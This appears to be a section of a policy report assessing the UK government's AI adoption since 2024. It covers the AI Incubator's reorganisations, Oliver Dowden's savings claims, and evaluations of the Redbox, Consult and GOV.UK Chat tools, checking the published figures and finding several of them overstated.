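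Nine months later, in a letter of 5 March 2026, the committee's chair, Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, was still asking for an "integrated implementation plan", which the NAO had recommended two years earlier (House of Commons, *AI efficiencies*, 2026). The government had by then published a digital roadmap, but he found it "short on detail as to precisely how and by when" the gains would arrive. In May DSIT replied on skills with a plan to raise the share of digital specialists in the civil service from 5% to 10% by 2030, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026).

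### Where the Incubator went

Labour kept the Incubator but took several months to move it. DSIT's ministers and senior officials began overseeing it on 1 September 2024. In January 2025 it merged with CDDO, the Government Digital Service and the Geospatial Commission, a location-data unit, under the Government Digital Service name. The Incubator's budget was due to follow in April and its staff in June. A group of Cabinet ministers, including the Chief Secretary to the Treasury, replaced Dowden's arrangements for supervising digital government. This brought the people who controlled the money into the discussion, as Dowden had tried to do with his funding condition.

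The Incubator kept its own identity inside the larger body and continued to recruit from outside. Horton (2025), in *Meta funds $1 million search for AI talent to boost UK government*, reported on a scheme to bring AI experts into the team for a year, funded by a Meta grant to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. This was a cheap way to get scarce skills, though slightly awkward when MPs had just warned about the dominance of a few large technology companies. The Incubator lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among its former employees' new employers, which suggests that it hired well and had trouble matching what those companies could offer.

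When the government broke up DSIT in July 2026, it returned AI adoption to the Cabinet Office but sent the Government Digital Service to a revived Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, according to its *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet. The fact sheet does not mention the Incubator, which could have gone to either department because it belonged to the Government Digital Service but worked on AI adoption. In August the senior MP Chi Onwurah said that the distribution of DSIT's teams "remains unconfirmed", according to Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026).

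Wherever the Incubator ends up, the new arrangement again separates responsibility for AI adoption from the organisation that runs the government's shared digital services. The Institute for Government, a think tank, acknowledged that DSIT had struggled at first to influence other departments. But it pointed out that DSIT had only just recovered from the previous reorganisation, and warned that another would create more uncertainty and distract people from the work.

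## The tools and the promised savings

Dowden expected AI to take over routine paperwork, so that departments would need fewer officials and smaller budgets. Before the Imperial speech he told journalists that AI was "the only way" to put headcount on a sustainable downward path, as Markson reported in *Dowden* (2024). He blamed the growth in staff numbers on the pandemic and preparations for leaving the European Union, and wanted AI to do what he called the "dogsbody work".

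Saving an official's time does not in itself cut the pay bill, because the official may put a free hour to good use by clearing a backlog or doing a job more carefully. Dowden promised this kind of benefit at Imperial, where he said AI would free public servants "to do the important work that they do best". According to Digital Watch's *UK NAO guide sets AI oversight questions for public bodies*, the NAO has since warned that faster individual tasks do not automatically produce savings for a whole organisation, particularly where the work still needs approvals or human judgement.

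Still, departments could use the time saved to reduce staff numbers without making anyone redundant. Nearly 38,000 people left the civil service in 2025–26, as Markson reported in *Civil Service Statistics* (2026). A department could shrink quickly by not replacing its leavers, if its new tools could do their work.

### The savings figures

Dowden's largest savings figure was £24 billion a year, which he credited to the think tank IPPR. He told the Telegraph that this was "the sort of target we should be aiming for", according to Total Telecom.

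Civil service job cuts could not have saved anything close to the £24 billion. In *End to Civil Service expansion and review of equality and diversity spending* (2023), the Treasury put the cost of a typical official at about £45,000 a year (£32,000 in wages and £13,000 in other costs). At that rate, all 457,000 officials outside the devolved governments cost about £21 billion a year, and cutting 66,000 posts, the government's target at the time, would save about £3 billion. Most of the £24 billion would have to come from the wider public sector, or from something other than civil service pay.

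Dowden gave no source for his other two figures. He said fraud and error in pharmacies cost taxpayers £1 billion a year, which is the size of the problem, not an estimate of what AI could recover. He also said a tool for summarising consultation responses could save central government up to £80 million a year.

### The target of 66,000 posts

The target of cutting 66,000 posts is about 14% of the Treasury's figure of 457,000 civil servants. Both numbers are full-time equivalents, which count part-timers as fractions, and both exclude staff of the devolved governments. Press reports in early 2024 put the civil service at 519,780 people, which would make the cut about 13%. That total almost certainly counts every part-timer as a whole person, because the Treasury's full-time equivalent figure for June 2023 was only about 488,000 even with the devolved governments included.

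*Hunt confirms timeline for 66,000 civil service job cuts in Autumn Statement* (Markson, 2023) reports that the civil service had grown by about 66,000 since 2019, and that the government wanted to return it to its earlier size by the end of the next spending review period. The target came from that growth, not from any estimate of what AI could do. Dowden then offered AI as the way to meet it.

A later trial gives a rough idea of how much office software alone might have helped Dowden reach the target. An October 2025 government announcement, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, said that Microsoft's Copilot assistant could save officials two weeks a year, or about 4% of their time. Even if departments turned all the time saved by 457,000 officials into job cuts, they would remove roughly 18,000 posts, a little over a quarter of the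 target. Better tools could save more, but Dowden had no measurement of this kind when he made his case.

### The PCS union's objection

Fran Heathcote, general secretary of the civil service union PCS, replied that if Dowden was serious about cutting 66,000 posts through AI, he should "come clean". She said this would mean he wanted software "to judge and decide upon citizens" in the benefits, tax and justice systems.

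She was right that cuts on this scale would have to reach those services. The five largest departments, which run prisons, benefits, tax, defence and immigration, employ more than two-thirds of all civil servants, according to the Institute for Government's *Civil service staff numbers*. But the cuts would not necessarily mean that software made the decisions. A caseworker with a good summary of a file may decide more cases in a day. Dowden had also said at Imperial that there must be "a clear distinction" between AI's suggestions and human decision-making.

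That distinction is harder to maintain as departments cut staff. An official with less time for each case will rely more on the summary and may approve whatever the software suggests. Dowden did not say how a department would notice this.

Dowden and the union were closer on automated decisions than the exchange suggests. PCS was considering an agreement that would prohibit systems that took people out of decisions, and Dowden's principle would also have ruled those systems out. They disagreed mainly about who should benefit from the time saved. Dowden wanted a smaller payroll, while PCS wanted shorter hours and higher pay for existing staff.

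### Redbox

The Incubator's best-known early tool was Redbox, named after ministers' red boxes. It gave civil servants a secure way to use large language models, AI systems trained on very large amounts of text. Officials could upload documents, including sensitive ones, and ask for a summary, a redraft or an answer to a question.

A language model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so the early version of Redbox first searched the uploaded documents for the passages most relevant to the question. It then gave those passages to Anthropic's model Claude, which used them to write an answer. NHS England's *Redbox Copilot* calls this method "Retrieval Augmented Generation". NHS England's staff helped make the answers cite their sources, so that officials could check claims against the original documents. Retrieval makes invented answers less likely, but the search can still miss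 a relevant passage, and the model can misread the ones it is given.

By February 2025 Redbox had about 2,000 users in the Cabinet Office, DSIT and 10 Downing Street, and was gaining around 150 a week, according to DSIT. Users could choose between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They uploaded 7,000 documents that month, an average of three or four each, which suggests that most used it for occasional jobs rather than for most of their reading. DSIT said that Redbox was not part of any decision-making process, and every answer carried a reminder to check for mistakes. This kept Redbox within the limit Dowden had set, but it relied on busy officials to do the checking.

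Redbox peaked at 5,330 users, and more than 6,000 civil servants used it in all. The Incubator retired it in December 2025 because Microsoft and other companies had started to offer similar assistants inside software that departments already used, often under existing contracts. In May 2026 the digital government minister, Ian Murray, told MPs that commercial products had superseded several of the government's internal pilots, as reported in Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026).

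This was a sensible decision. Redbox had been a reasonable stopgap, because the Cabinet Office banned ChatGPT and many officials would otherwise have had no approved tool of this kind. But the decision weakened the case for building shared tools centrally, since departments could get much the same thing from a supplier. The Incubator for AI published its lessons from the project, but *Insights*, its list of publications, contains no evaluation of how much time or money Redbox saved.

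The Department for Business and Trade (DBT) kept its own version of Redbox, which it had running within a month in 2024 with the help of the Incubator's code and staff. It later rebuilt so much of the tool that it renamed it DBT Assist. In *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026), two members of the department's team describe replacing the blank chat box with tools for particular jobs. One checks the argument and evidence in submissions to ministers, and another extracts information about companies from internal databases. They argue that the most general tools are not the most valuable in government. This is plausible, since Microsoft can sell a general assistant to everyone, but their evidence for the benefits is mainly praise from users.

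### Consult

Consult, the tool for analysing public consultations that Dowden mentioned at Imperial, is supported by much better evidence. The government runs about 600 consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. Officials or contractors normally read a sample, list the common themes, and then record which themes appear in each response.

Consult groups the responses to a question by topic and proposes a list of themes. The policy team then edits the list, merging some themes and adding others. A language model assigns one or more of the agreed themes to each response, and a dashboard shows how often each theme appears. Officials can check and correct these assignments.

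The Incubator tested Consult on live consultations by asking people to review its choices. It measured agreement with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong themes and missed ones:

F1 = (2 × matching themes) ÷ (2 × matching themes + wrong themes + missed themes)

If Consult assigns themes A and B to a response and the reviewer thinks A, B and C apply, the score is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. The Incubator averaged these scores over all the responses.

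| Consultation (2025) | Responses with Consult's themes unchanged | Consult's F1 score against reviewers | F1 score between reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish Government, cosmetic procedures | 60% | 0.76 | Not measured |
| Independent Water Commission | 64–69% | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Department for Work and Pensions, disability benefits | 73% | 0.82 | 0.71 |

The benefits test was the largest, with 125 reviewers and 87,738 responses. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) concluded that Consult agreed with reviewers more than they agreed with each other. It also found that the tool performed equally well on responses from people with and without a disability, which was important to check because the consultation was about disability benefits.

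However, the comparison between Consult and the reviewers is biased towards the software. Reviewers saw Consult's suggestions and changed the ones they disagreed with, typically spending about 20 seconds on a response. Both make agreement more likely. Starting from Consult's suggestions also makes the reviewers look inconsistent. If one reviewer corrects only the first response in a pile and another corrects only the second, each disagrees with Consult once, but they disagree with each other twice. A fairer test would have some people assign themes without seeing Consult's answers.

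The October 2025 announcement made the gap look even larger by reporting that Consult agreed with at least one of the two groups of water reviewers 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison favoured Consult because it could match either group, whereas each group could match only the other. Consult matched each group separately 64% to 69% of the time, which is still higher than 55% but much closer.

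Consult's other weakness was that it often missed themes that were not on its list. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) found that in the Scottish test, reviewers marked 793 responses as containing some other theme, while Consult marked 47. The problem was smaller in the benefits test, where reviewers found no suitable theme for 4.5% of responses. The order of the most common themes barely changed when people corrected Consult's work, and this order is usually what ministers want to know. But a single response can point out a serious flaw in a policy, and a count of themes will not reveal it. The Water Commission sensibly had its staff read the responses from stakeholder organisations in full.

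Consult sorted the Water Commission's 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. At the Scottish reviewers' pace, they could have read about 3,400 responses in that time, so they must have checked only a sample. On a DSIT consultation with 800 responses, officials found the themes faster but still had to read every response to write their report.

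The government now estimates that analysing consultations by hand takes officials 75,000 days a year and costs £20 million in staff time. That is a quarter of Dowden's £80 million, a figure he did not explain and which may have included fees for contractors. The saving will be somewhat less than £20 million because departments will still have to pay for the checking. The 75,000 days are equivalent to about 340 full-time posts, or 0.5 per cent of the 66,000. Consult had supported 38 live consultations by 2026, and the government plans to offer it to every central department from 2027.

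### GOV.UK Chat

Dowden also announced GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot to help people find government information and services. The Government Digital Service, rather than the Incubator, built it and had begun work in 2023. It answers questions using only the guidance published on the government's website, which runs to about 80,000 pages.

More than 10,000 people tried GOV.UK Chat in two pilots. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest tests to 90%, thanks to the team's work and better underlying models. The standard was fairly strict, as assessors often marked answers inaccurate for covering only part of the question. The chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the accuracy figure covers only the questions it answered, about four in five questions within its scope received a fully accurate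 reply.

Answers took 10.7 seconds on average. Users accepted this but were happier when the team simulated faster replies. The safeguards stopped all 508 attempts to trick the system into giving an inappropriate or harmful response. The team reported that 73% of app users found the chatbot useful, based on a survey with only 45 responses.

An error rate of one in ten matters because a wrong answer about tax or benefits can cost someone money. The chatbot links to the original guidance and tells users to check it. This is a reasonable precaution, but having to check every answer reduces the time saved.

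The Government Digital Service made the chatbot available in the GOV.UK app without publicity on 26 March 2026 and officially launched it on 14 May. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). That was about 300 a day.

The government hopes the chatbot will take pressure off call centres. Trendall (2026), in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, reported that some call centres receive around 100,000 calls a day and that the chatbot could handle up to half of them. The chatbot's early use was tiny by comparison, though few people knew it existed and the app had only 563,000 registered users. The launch announcement gave no figure for calls avoided.

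### The pharmacy and asylum pilots

The Incubator does not appear to have published results for the other two pilots that Dowden described at Imperial. One was to flag fraud and error in pharmacies, and the other was to help move asylum seekers out of hotels more efficiently, which he said would save "further millions". The Incubator's list of evaluations up to June 2026 includes neither.

This does not prove that the pilots failed. The Incubator may have handed them to other departments or dropped them early, which is normal for a pilot. But there is no basis for counting any savings from them. The Incubator later built a tool for pharmacists called MedGuard, but it was meant to find patients at risk from taking several medicines at once, not to detect fraud. The government has since closed that project too.

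### Civil service numbers since 2024

The civil service has grown since Dowden left office. It had the equivalent of 513,000 full-time staff in June 2024 and 524,000 in March 2026, the most since 2005, according to *Civil service headcount rises to 524,000* (Markson, 2026). The March headcount, which counts each part-timer as one person, was 558,000. The full-time equivalent then fell by 450, to 523,185 in June 2026. The Institute for Government attributed the fall at least partly to voluntary exit schemes and doubted that it was the start of a trend.

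Those exit schemes are the clearest cause of recent job cuts. Departments expect more than 8,500 people to leave through them by March 2027, at a cost of £536 million, or about £63,000 each, according to the National Audit Office. The schemes are meant to help departments meet targets for cutting their administration budgets. The Cabinet Office, Dowden's old department, has shrunk the fastest. It lost 800 posts, 13% of its staff, in the last three months of 2025, after opening exit schemes, as Markson reported in *Cabinet Office headcount drops by 13% in one quarter* (2026).

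Elsewhere, ministers chose to hire more staff. The tax authority recruited thousands of people to pursue unpaid tax, and the Ministry of Justice took on probation officers. AI could still have removed the need for some posts, because the civil service might have grown even faster without it.

No published audit appears to attribute a fall in civil service numbers to AI. The National Audit Office's *Government workforce planning* (July 2026) reported that all 17 main departments planned savings from workforce changes over the next three years, and that most expected digital tools and AI to contribute. The published plans did not show how departments had calculated these savings. The auditors recommended that the Treasury tell departments how to calculate the savings they expect from new technology and how to report the ones they achieve. By then the government hoped to save £45 billion a year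 through digital technology and AI together, nearly twice the figure Dowden had quoted (Dunton, 2026, *Cabinet Office and HM Treasury urged to ‘up their game’*).
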